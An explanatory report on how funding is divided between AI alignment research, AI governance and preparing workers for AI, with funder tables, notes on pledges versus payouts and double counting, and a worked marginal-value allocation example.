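# How money is divided between AI alignment research, AI governance and preparing workers for AI

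## The kinds of work that compete for the money

Philanthropies, governments and AI companies fund work that they hope will make advanced artificial intelligence turn out well. Some of the money goes to computer scientists who study why AI systems behave as they do, some to lawyers and former officials who draft rules, and some to economists who track wages. These activities have little in common beyond their purpose, but they increasingly share donors, so funding one often leaves less money for the others.

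A foundation with $1 billion for "making AGI benefit humanity" could spend it on a test for deception in a language model, a campaign for a new statute, a study of unemployed graduates or a trial of an Alzheimer's drug, so the stated purpose barely helps its board divide the money. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, is in a similar position. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. He named four areas (life sciences, jobs, "AI resilience" and community programmes) but did not say how the money would be divided among them.

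Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as people or better. There is no agreed threshold for AGI, and researchers argue over whether particular systems qualify. Donors don't need to settle this to see why AGI matters, since such a system could replace people in most office jobs, including building AI.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a modern system by adjusting billions of numerical settings until its answers score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. A system that scores well in training may still behave badly in situations the training left out.

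Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as mass death or permanent loss of human control. Misaligned systems could cause such harm, but so could people who deliberately misuse AI, for example by using a perfectly obedient system to design a pathogen. Solving alignment would therefore leave part of the risk in place, and donors who care only about catastrophe can still disagree about what to fund.

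### Alignment research, governance and labour-market preparation

Technical alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to test whether they do. Researchers design training methods, examine the internal workings of trained systems and build test situations that would expose hidden faults. In a typical grant, OpenAI's nonprofit gave the University of California, Berkeley, $950,000 in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The money paid for "superalignment" research, OpenAI's term for work on keeping control of systems more capable than the people supervising them.

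Funders often group alignment research under the wider label "technical safety". Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, runs one such fund, which Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* describes as supporting research to make systems "trustworthy, robust, controllable and aligned". Robustness and control overlap with alignment but are not the same. For instance, a developer might keep a badly aligned system from doing damage by restricting what it can access. A funder's total for technical safety is therefore an upper limit on its spending on alignment itself.

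AI governance is work on the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that decide how AI is built and used. A good deal of it is policy research, such as comparing ways to make a developer liable for harm, and a good deal is the drafting of technical standards that companies or regulators can adopt. Grants here tend to be modest. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance projects, listed as *Request for Proposals* with a deadline in January 2026, put them at $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. (An AI system generated the text of that listing, by its own notice, so the figures deserve a little caution.)

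Advocacy is the part of governance work that tries to get particular policies adopted, through lobbying, public campaigns or elections. It is treated separately here because the law and donors' own rules do the same. *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026), in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, notes that the OpenAI Foundation may not make political donations because American law forbids nonprofits of its type to do so. Companies face no such general ban. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave money to Public First Action, a policy campaign group, and called the donation one way of drawing attention to the debate over AI policy. But *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a new charitable fund, rules out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. Whether a donor counts as funding governance may therefore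 depend on whether one looks at the company or its charitable fund.

Labour-market preparation covers measuring AI's effects on jobs and pay, helping affected workers, and designing ways to share income if wages fall as a share of the economy. The fullest plan is Siddarth and Zaremba's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, which describes how the OpenAI Foundation intends to use an initial $250 million. They want something like the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for the AI transition, to track employment, wages and firms' behaviour, and better maps of which tasks make up which jobs. For workers, they list support during a job search, easier access to unemployment insurance and help applying their experience in new roles. They acknowledge that the evidence on traditional retraining is mixed.

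Siddarth and Zaremba write that the help for workers is not designed for a world in which gains concentrate dramatically or much less income flows through wages. Income sharing is meant for that world, and they propose to study taxes that fall on capital instead of labour, and public wealth funds modelled on those of Norway and Alaska. A funder who expects a rough decade followed by recovery would pay for the worker support, while one who expects human labour to lose most of its market value would regard it as a stopgap.

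Siddarth and Zaremba named no recipients when they announced the programme. A $50 million partnership between the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation offers a related kind of labour-market grant, as the Colombian magazine Semana reported in *Rockefeller y OpenAI anuncian una alianza de US$50 millones* (2026). The partners offer $500,000 to $2 million over 24 months for AI projects in city services. One of their four areas is connecting unemployed and underemployed people with jobs, training and benefits.

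### Health, science and community grants

Other applicants will also seek money from the board with $1 billion. Health will probably be the largest rival, because its supporters can argue that curing diseases is the most direct way for AGI to benefit humanity. Taylor put life sciences first in his update, with Alzheimer's research, open medical datasets and neglected high-mortality diseases as the first projects.

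"Health" funding can also exclude the development of AI tools for medicine. In June 2026 Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised a $10–30 million Coefficient Giving call meant to ensure that advances in AI improve wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. The call excluded building new AI tools for particular health outcomes. It offered money for research and for developing and implementing policy, so some of its grants would also count as governance funding.

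Science grants are smaller so far. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI committed a combined $15 million in funding and resources to help mathematicians evaluate AI-assisted results and agree on standards for using AI tools, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). In *Supporting Communities* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million in community grants for 163 local American nonprofits that provide services, art or journalism, an average of about $307,000 each.

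Some grants are meant to spread AI's gains or soften its effects rather than to prevent catastrophe. This broader-benefit spending consists mostly of health, community and labour-market grants, and also includes the mathematics grants.

### Cases on the boundary

The definitions sort grants by the outcome the money is meant to change rather than by the recipient's profession, since some engineers do governance work and economists sometimes design tests for AI systems.

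Model evaluations are the hardest work to classify. Developing a new test for whether a system deceives its users is alignment research, even if a regulator later adopts the test. Funding the regulator's testing staff, or a standard that sets which result should block a release, is governance spending. A test of whether a system could help someone build a weapon measures what the system can do, regardless of what anyone intended, and belongs with governance when its purpose is to inform a decision about release. Real budgets are harder to divide. Taylor places independent testing, industry standards and foundational safety research under a single heading, "AI Model Safety", and splitting it between alignment and governance requires seeing the individual grants.

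Work on verifying treaties is easier to place. Suppose two governments agree to limit the training of very large models, and engineers design a device that lets each side check the other's data centres. This work is as technical as any alignment research, but it is governance because it makes an agreement enforceable and does not change a model's goals. Coefficient Giving classifies such work the same way, including both "technical AI governance" and international coordination in its *Request for Proposals* for governance.

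A wage-insurance pilot temporarily pays part of the difference in wages to workers who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. Siddarth and Zaremba list expanding such insurance among the things they might support. This counts as labour-market preparation because it doesn't change how AI is built or used. In the same programme, they also express interest in giving workers "agency over AI deployment", which overlaps with AI governance because a rule about when an employer may hand a task to an AI system both protects workers and governs AI.

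Biosecurity is better treated as a separate category competing for the money, because it fits none of the three. Better detection of outbreaks reduces catastrophic risk, including the risk from people who use AI to design pathogens, but it would be useful even if AI did not exist. The OpenAI Foundation includes biosecurity in AI resilience, its name for protecting society against AI's risks, along with model safety, cybersecurity and the protection of young people. Treating the whole AI resilience budget as alignment spending would therefore mean counting disease surveillance and research on children's use of chatbots as alignment.

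Discounted access to a company's own models has to be valued before it can be assigned to a category. Anthropic keeps its discounts for nonprofits and scientific institutions inside the company, alongside its safety research, because both have for-profit value as well as public benefit. Its Claude Corps programme, which Fortune (2026) described in June, pays fellows to work at nonprofits. It also gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each, or at least $4 million in total, plus free credits to use Claude. The credits are harder to price than the cash, since serving extra requests normally costs a company less than it charges for them, and a host that builds its work around Claude may later become a paying customer.

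Some announcements combine cash and free access in one figure. NDTV reported that Anthropic gave a single figure of $5 million for its funding, computing power and Claude access for mathematicians. By contrast, recipients of the OpenAI Foundation's community grants may choose any AI tool or none, and the city-services programme does not require the use of OpenAI's products. Free access should be counted in the same category as the recipient's work, with its stated value listed separately from cash.

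### Who pays

Four sources supply the money, and they face different constraints. Independent philanthropies such as Coefficient Giving can fund critics of AI companies as readily as research the companies would welcome. Company-linked foundations and funds get their money from the companies' shares. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit with formal control over OpenAI, while Anthropic's new fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which Anthropic says it chose for flexibility.

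AI companies also fund their own research. Their staff have an advantage over outsiders because much alignment work needs access to the newest models, but the managers who set the research budget also decide what to sell. Governments, the remaining source, fund academic research and public testing bodies. They also support workers on a scale that foundations can't. A foundation may test wage insurance in one region, but extending it to a whole workforce takes legislation and a tax base.

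### Pledges, grants and payouts

A pledge is an announced intention, a grant is an award to a named recipient, and a payout is money transferred. Press reports often confuse them. For OpenAI's nonprofit in 2024, WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) describes $7.6 million as "granted out", while Observer describes about $7.6 million as "disbursed". The difference may be trivial at that scale, but it matters a great deal when the figures reach billions.

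Assets can also be confused with spending, but a large endowment does not itself count as funding for any of the three kinds of work. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times on a tax filing, puts the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The foundation made about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly one dollar for every 4,000 it held. Giving then rose quickly. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, published by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 on 4 December 2026, reported $1 billion in approved grant commitments over the previous eight months, with hundreds of millions of dollars paid out.

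| Date | OpenAI Foundation money | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience, with no time frame | Pledge | WTOP News |
| Calendar year 2025 | About $41 million to more than 200 organisations | Grant | Slashdot |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion over the next year | Pledge | Taylor |
| May 2026 | $250 million for work on jobs and the economy | Pledge | La Nación |
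| Eight months to early December 2026 | $1 billion in approved commitments | Grant, if each has a named recipient | 凤凰网 |
| By early December 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Payout | 凤凰网 |

The rows cannot be added together, because part of the $1 billion in the March pledge counts towards the earlier $25 billion, and the same dollar can appear as a pledge one year, a grant the next and a payout after that. The value of pledged shares is also uncertain, because it changes with the company's value. Anthropic's promise of 5% of its shares to its new fund still needed stockholder approval when the company announced it in October 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reported that the company had not disclosed detailed governance arrangements or a timetable for distributing money.

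### Comparing one use with another

Once the board has sorted its applications and put the sums in the same units, it still needs a way to compare the applications. Four terms recur in arguments about how to do this.

Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar, not the average good done by each dollar so far. The two can differ because a field with a strong record may already have funded its best ideas, and one with a poor record may have an excellent proposal waiting. The board is allocating new money, so a field's record matters only as evidence about what the next grant would achieve.

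Neglectedness is how little is already being spent on a problem relative to its size. A neglected problem often still has cheap opportunities. But low spending can also mean that earlier donors looked and found nothing that worked, so the board also needs to ask about tractability, which is how much of the problem a given increase in spending would solve. Retraining could be neglected without being tractable. If AI displaced workers on a large scale, existing programmes might be far too small, but doubling them would still achieve little if the courses did not lead to better jobs.

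Absorptive capacity is how much new money a field can use in a year before the quality of what is funded falls sharply. Spending $1 billion in grants of about $1 million, roughly the size of the Berkeley award, means finding a thousand worthwhile projects, each with competent people who are free to run it. Unrestricted grants to established nonprofits can go out relatively fast because the organisations already exist. A young research field may have few people able to supervise newcomers, and a larger budget does not produce experienced supervisors within the year. Funders can raise the limit over time, so Coefficient Giving uses its governance call to offer money for training and mentorship programmes and general support for organisations, as well as for research.

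## How much is spent on each

Independent philanthropies gave roughly half a billion dollars to AI safety in 2025 and will probably commit more than twice that in 2026. The funders use "AI safety" to cover technical research, governance and training people for both. Foundations have also announced a few pledges of $500 million or more to prepare workers for AI, though public training budgets are far larger. AI companies may well spend more on technical safety than all the philanthropies together, but they don't publish the figures.

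The fullest list of funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund updates for people looking for grants. Manifund runs a website where donors publicly fund projects. The table gives its estimates as of 1 November 2026, and it warns that many are best guesses. The table leaves out the OpenAI Foundation, whose money comes from a company's shares. Manifund's guess for the foundation's AI safety grants in 2026 is $250 million.

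| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | A staff member's post |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors | $60M | $200M | A target in hiring material, since withdrawn |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | A stated ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation, a British pooled fund | No figure | $100M | A job posting |
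| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons, a new joint fund | $0 | $45M | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15M | $40M | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | $10M | $20M | A guess, as it has published no total |
| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | Almost $0 | $11M | Running total, extended to a full year |
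| GTR AI Safety Fund, based in Berlin | No figure | About $10M | A €50M pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Ten months' giving, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Money left when the old fund closed |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.6 billion for 2026. Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 62% of the 2026 total, so a 10% error in its 2026 figure would change that year's total as much as leaving out Macroscopic would.

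### Checking Coefficient's figures

Manifund reached $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's public grant lists. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund listed 189 grants for 2025, worth $324.3 million, and the fund for other opportunities in global catastrophic risk listed 43, worth $85 million. These lists change after the year ends. In the second half of September 2026, the smaller fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants.

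In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". The 2025 figure is higher than the total in the public list for the whole Navigating Transformative AI Fund, even though that fund also pays for governance. The public lists are therefore incomplete, and it is safer to treat $351 million as a minimum for 2025 than to treat $409 million as a maximum.

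The $1 billion figure for 2026 has covered different things over the year. In May, Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) put AI grants from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, at around $1 billion, with more to come from other donors that Coefficient Giving advises. A Coefficient Giving job advertisement used the same figure for AI and biosecurity combined. By September, Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, with biosecurity counted separately at more than $150 million so far.

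Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), dated March, warned that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026" because staff might prioritize longer-term growth. Six months later, that giving was on course to triple. Forecasts for the other funders, which publish less, deserve at least as much doubt.

Outsiders can't yet confirm the $1 billion from the grant lists. By mid-October the two funds' lists showed about $287 million for 2026, less than the $352 million that Coefficient says it committed in August alone. Much of the gap comes from three known awards that are missing from the lists: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving; more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned; and $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety.

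These figures are for grants awarded, not money paid out, and several of the grants cover more than one year. The Redwood grant is for two years, and a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is for three. Together they add $138 million to the 2026 total but would pay for only about $58 million of work a year if the recipients spent them evenly. When commitments are growing fast, a year's total therefore overstates what the field spends that year. This also affects the comparison with Coefficient's other causes. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion across all causes, which would make AI safety about half of the total.

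### How firm the other estimates are

The estimate for Longview has changed the most. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Longview's 2026 giving at about $350 million. Longview's website had given a running total of $89 million for AI at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June, so Manifund doubled the difference of $177 million. This assumes that Longview will give as much in the second half of the year as in the first, and that the website's total was up to date both times. Manifund now uses $200 million, a figure from a recruitment page that Longview has taken down.

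Even Longview's 2025 total is uncertain. A Longview staff member put it at over $60 million. A later job posting put it at over $75 million, but that figure covered all of Longview's causes. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for one of Longview's funds, gives over $50 million. Each figure is a minimum, so they don't strictly conflict. Payouts are on record for only one of Longview's AI funds. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports raising $20 million and paying out $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Most of the rest is money that donors gave on Longview's advice.

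The Survival and Flourishing Fund is easier to check because it publishes each recommendation. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded it since 2019. In 2025 the fund recommended 88 grants totalling $34.3 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the recipients by the work described on their websites and assigned about $29.4 million to AI. The figure ranges from $28.2 million to $30.6 million depending on how organisations that work on several causes are counted. Most of the rest went to biosecurity.

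SFF's main 2026 round recommended $63.1 million, more than double the July estimate of $30 million, which was the middle of the fund's own planning range. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder and is paying $29 million of the total. If AI's share stays at 86%, about $54 million of the round will go to AI.

The figures for Macroscopic and Astralis are weaker. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million across its focus areas, which include animal welfare and democracy as well as AI. Astralis said in an August job posting that it had "mobilized" more than $60 million in 2026 and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. The posting also set a goal of $100 million in grants for 2027, which suggests that some of the money mobilized in 2026 has not yet reached anyone.

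The Tactical Opportunities Fund says it has raised more than $30 million since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the $55 million the table shows it giving in two years. Manifund's grant database lists the fund's 2026 giving as $25 million, compared with $40 million in the table. Schmidt Sciences' $10 million for 2025 corresponds to a programme with 27 named projects, but by November 2026 the organisation had announced no winners from the three AI safety competitions it ran that year.

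A more cautious total uses only what the funders have documented and otherwise assumes no growth. Counting Coefficient at $351 million, Longview at $50 million and SFF's AI grants at $29 million lowers the 2025 total from $566 million to about $490 million. The 2026 total is about $1.3 billion if Longview, Macroscopic, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and Schmidt Sciences stay at their 2025 levels and Astralis stays at the $60 million already mobilised. Reasonable working ranges are therefore $490–570 million for 2025 and $1.3–1.6 billion for 2026. These are not confidence intervals, and unlisted donors could make the true figures higher.

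### The same dollar in two rows

Manifund acknowledges that its rows overlap but thinks this hardly affects the overall picture. This is right for the small funds. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 and is sending about $2 million of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, so both rows include that money. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.8 million through Manifund's website in the first ten months of 2026, which Manifund presumably counts as well. In 2025, Coefficient made a three-year, $25.6 million grant to BlueDot, which now makes its own grants. Together, these overlaps could inflate the 2026 total by perhaps $16 million, or 1%.

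Double counting could be a larger problem with Longview. Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* explains that its clients can pay into its funds or give directly to the organisations it recommends. Donations from a client who also takes advice from Coefficient, or who contributes to a pooled fund such as Astralis, may appear in two funders' totals. The published figures aren't enough to measure this overlap.

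Adding the amounts recipients announce to funders' totals would be a worse mistake, because it would count money twice. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its funders. The table already includes most or all of that money.

### Separating technical work from governance

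The best single set of figures comes from Coefficient Giving, which says its technical team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The team had concluded that more capable AI models made experimental safety research easier, and that the field now lacked money and people more than ideas. It then published a detailed call for proposals and simplified its approval process.

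The $157 million is 38% of Manifund's $409 million total for Coefficient. Most of the remaining $252 million is split between security work and Coefficient's teams for governance, capacity building and projects that assume very short timelines, but the published totals don't break it down. Much of the $252 million trains or supports technical researchers, so it shouldn't all be counted as governance spending.

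Schmidt Sciences' $10 million in 2025 was for technical research, but the split is unknown for most of the other funders. Longview's Frontier AI Fund supports communications and advocacy as well as engineering and research. SFF publishes its recipients, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* treats AI as a single category. Macroscopic's only named AI programme is in governance, but Macroscopic also funds work on cooperation between AI systems, some of it technical.

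Philanthropic spending on technical safety in 2025 was between about $167 million and $308 million, depending on how much of the unsorted $141 million from the smaller funders was technical. Governance has no comparable minimum, but on the same figures it received less than $393 million, and probably much less, because that limit includes all of Coefficient's security and capacity-building grants.

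Older data suggest that governance funding was not far behind funding for technical safety. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum study of 323 documented events, found $18.4 million of itemised governance grants in 2023, compared with $24.6 million for technical safety. Governance had received only $0.4 million in 2018. But the study classified $326 million of the $764 million it recorded since 2005 as field-building, which includes fellowships, regranting funds and some large government programmes. This money is hard to assign to either governance or technical safety.

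A single grant to MATS, a research training programme for newcomers to the field, may train people for both alignment research and AI governance. MATS began as a student side project with $250,000 from Coefficient in 2019 and now trains around 100 people in each cohort. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security, some at AI companies and some in government institutions.

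Manifund built its grant database, Trace, partly to answer questions like this. *Announcing Trace* reported that the database covered $2.8 billion across more than 4,500 grants, and by November 2026 the total had reached $3.5 billion. Trace can break the money down by cause, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that they may be wrong. Trace also includes guesses for funders that don't report their grants. Individual grants account for only 9% of the total recorded for the Tactical Opportunities Fund. These data are too rough to support an exact percentage for governance.

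### Government money for AI safety

*A genealogy of AI safety* also lists public money. Britain accounts for the most, with $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and funds research, and $74 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Canada follows with $36.5 million, the US National Science Foundation with $20 million and Australia with $19.7 million. The five amounts total about $309 million, mostly committed since 2023, and several cover more than one year.

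*A genealogy of AI safety* concludes from records like these that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but this is very doubtful. Its funding chart counts only grants it could itemise, which came to $335 million for all funders from 2024 to mid-2026. Coefficient alone reports committing $351 million in 2025. Governments' share looks large because a few big public programmes are easier to find and record than hundreds of private grants.

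Government totals can also contain private money. The UK institute's Alignment Project, a fund for independent research, is worth more than £27 million. Its grants are usually £50,000 to £1 million, and nearly all of the money counts as spending on technical alignment research. OpenAI announced a contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Similarly, $5 million of the National Science Foundation's $20 million came from Coefficient.

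The rest of the UK institute's budget includes model testing, so it is harder to classify. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started much smaller, with Congress allowing its predecessor up to $10 million in fiscal 2024. The center now works with DARPA (the US military's research agency) and the National Science Foundation on AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million a year for each project on the interpretability, control and robustness of AI systems. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so its running costs are mainly governance spending.

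Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that government safety institutes had also struggled to keep their staff, and that he expected philanthropy to move faster. Berger runs a philanthropic funder, so he has an interest in saying this, but an institute that can't keep experienced testers gets less from its budget than the amount suggests.

### Labour-market preparation

The largest pledge specifically for workers came in June 2026. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that RAISE US, a new nonprofit, was starting with more than $500 million for education and training. Its founders are Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana. They plan to test programmes with officials in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and are considering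 corporate tax changes that would encourage firms to keep people in work.

RAISE US is only partly independent of the AI industry. Its anchor partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so part of its money may also appear in those organisations' totals.

Two pledges from 2025 are partly for labour-market work. Humanity AI, a group of American foundations, promised $500 million over five years for labour and the economy, democracy, education, culture and security. NextLadder Ventures, whose backers include the Gates Foundation and Ballmer Group, has $1 billion over 15 years for tools that help Americans on low incomes, many of whose problems are unrelated to AI. Spread evenly, these pledges come to $100 million and about $67 million a year.

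Public spending is much larger. Grants to American states under the main federal training law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, were about $2.9 billion in fiscal 2024. If RAISE US spent its $500 million over five years, it would add around 3% to that each year. Governments also fund AI skills directly. Britain announced its £187 million TechFirst programme in 2025, though it is mainly for school pupils and students and does little for workers who have lost a job.

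The private money is even smaller relative to the job losses that some forecasters expect. ABC News cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs over five years. At that upper limit, RAISE US would have $20 for each lost job, which would pay for pilots but not for the programmes that would follow.

### Spending by purpose

The next table sorts the money by purpose. The rows cover different periods and sometimes share dollars, so they should not be added.

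| Purpose and payer | Period | Amount | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI safety, independent philanthropy | 2025 | $490–570M | Incomplete grant lists |
| All AI safety, independent philanthropy | 2026, expected | $1.3–1.6B | Targets and multi-year grants |
| Technical safety, independent philanthropy | 2025 | $167–308M | Smaller funders' split unknown |
| Governance, independent philanthropy | 2025 | Below $393M | Ceiling includes security and training |
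| AI safety research and institutes, five public funders | Mostly since 2023 | About $309M | Mixes technical work and governance |
| Labour-market preparation, RAISE US | Pledged by June 2026 | More than $500M | Company partners; may overlap |
| Labour-market preparation, Humanity AI and NextLadder | 5 and 15 years | $1.5B | Covers much besides AI and jobs |
| General job training, US federal grants to states | Fiscal 2024 | $2.9B | Not specific to AI |
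| Technical safety inside AI companies | Any year | Undisclosed | See below |

By these figures, announced private funding for preparing workers for AI is of the same order of magnitude as that for technical safety, though the yearly amount is probably smaller. Public funding differs more. Governments already run training and unemployment programmes that could expand if AI displaced many workers, whereas public funding for AI safety is small and recent.

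### What AI companies spend on their own safety research

AI companies disclose their gifts to outside researchers much more readily than their internal budgets. One example is OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project. In 2023, a group of companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a safety research fund of more than $10 million, which now appears to be winding down. In October 2026, NVIDIA promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years, though providing it may cost NVIDIA much less.

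OpenAI says only that it invests "heavily" in alignment and safety research. Outsiders can estimate such budgets from the size of the safety teams, their likely salaries and a multiplier for other costs. One such estimate, last updated in January 2025, came to about $32 million a year for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It assumed teams of 5 to 40 people at each company and probably left out much of the cost of computing. The leading companies have grown so much since then that the estimate is best treated as an outdated minimum.

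Even if companies disclosed their safety spending, the figures would depend on what each company counted as safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, began partly as alignment research but is now a standard way to make a chatbot useful. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that the number of papers matching the term rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as the method became ordinary machine learning. A company that counted all such training as safety could report a very large safety budget without doing any more to prevent catastrophe.

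In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. This was a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's capacity grew tenfold, it would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI has not published how much the team received.

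In the same month, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called in the journal Science for large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. No leading developer has publicly reported reaching a third. For a company with a $6 billion research budget, a third would be $2 billion a year, more than all the independent funders in Manifund's table together expect to commit in 2026.

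## How to decide where the next dollar goes

Which field a donor should fund next depends on marginal value, the good that the next dollar would do in each field. The totals for 2025 and 2026 don't measure this.

A donor should divide the budget so that the last dollar does equal good in every purpose that gets money, and give nothing to a purpose whose first dollar would do less. If the last dollar for alignment did less good than the last dollar for governance, the donor could do more good by moving a dollar from alignment to governance.

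Coefficient Giving followed this rule in some of its work when it was still called Open Philanthropy. Oehlsen (2024) explains in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* that its staff tried to express the benefits of grants against early death, illness and poverty in a single unit, then funded the best areas until their marginal returns were equal. A funder can do this by setting one "bar" for every grant. Before 2019, Open Philanthropy used a "100x" bar, meaning that benefits had to be worth 100 times the cost. It valued a year of healthy life at $50,000, so a grant had to save such a year for $500 or less. Donors have no comparable unit for weighing a test for deception in AI systems against a wage-insurance pilot, so they have to rely on their own judgment for much of the comparison.

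### A worked example

Suppose a donor has $1 billion to divide between alignment research, governance and preparing workers for AI. Let T be everyone's total spending on one of these purposes, including the donor's, and let the benefit be w × ln(T), where w is a weight and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of T then adds the same benefit, about 0.69w. The next dollar adds about w/T, so it adds half as much once T has doubled.

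All the numbers in the table are invented. They are not the estimates in the previous section.

| Purpose | Weight | Existing spending | Value of next $1M | New money | Value of next $1M afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 60 | $600M | 0.10 | $600M | 0.05 |
| Governance | 30 | $200M | 0.15 | $400M | 0.05 |
| Labour | 10 | $1,000M | 0.01 | $0 | 0.01 |

Governance has half the weight of alignment but a third of the existing spending, so the next dollar does more good there. The donor gives governance the first $100 million, which brings its total to $300 million and lowers the value of its next $1 million to 0.10, the same as alignment's. The donor then splits the remaining $900 million between the two, giving alignment two dollars for every dollar that goes to governance. Labour gets nothing because its first $1 million is worth only 0.01. The donor would need more than $8.2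 billion for it to make sense to give labour anything.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many donors compare fields by asking how important, tractable and neglected each problem is. Coefficient Giving created this test, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into a formula. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, uses three quantities:

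- Importance is the good done for each percent of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percent of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources that an extra dollar represents.

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, because the percentages cancel. In the worked example, the weight combines importance and tractability, while 1/T measures neglectedness. A huge problem can therefore have a small weight if doubling the spending on it would achieve little.

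80,000 Hours scores the three quantities on logarithmic scales, so that users can add scores instead of multiplying. Two extra points mean a tenfold difference. A problem with $1 billion a year of direct spending scores 4 for neglectedness, and one with $100 million scores 6. With the invented figures, governance scores about 5.4 and alignment about 4.4, a gap of one point for a threefold difference in spending.

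Tractability is usually the hardest to score, because it requires a forecast. Researchers can use experience with earlier bed nets to estimate how many lives more nets would save. For a problem that needs new techniques, such as alignment, 80,000 Hours relies on judgement, ideally from a survey of experts.

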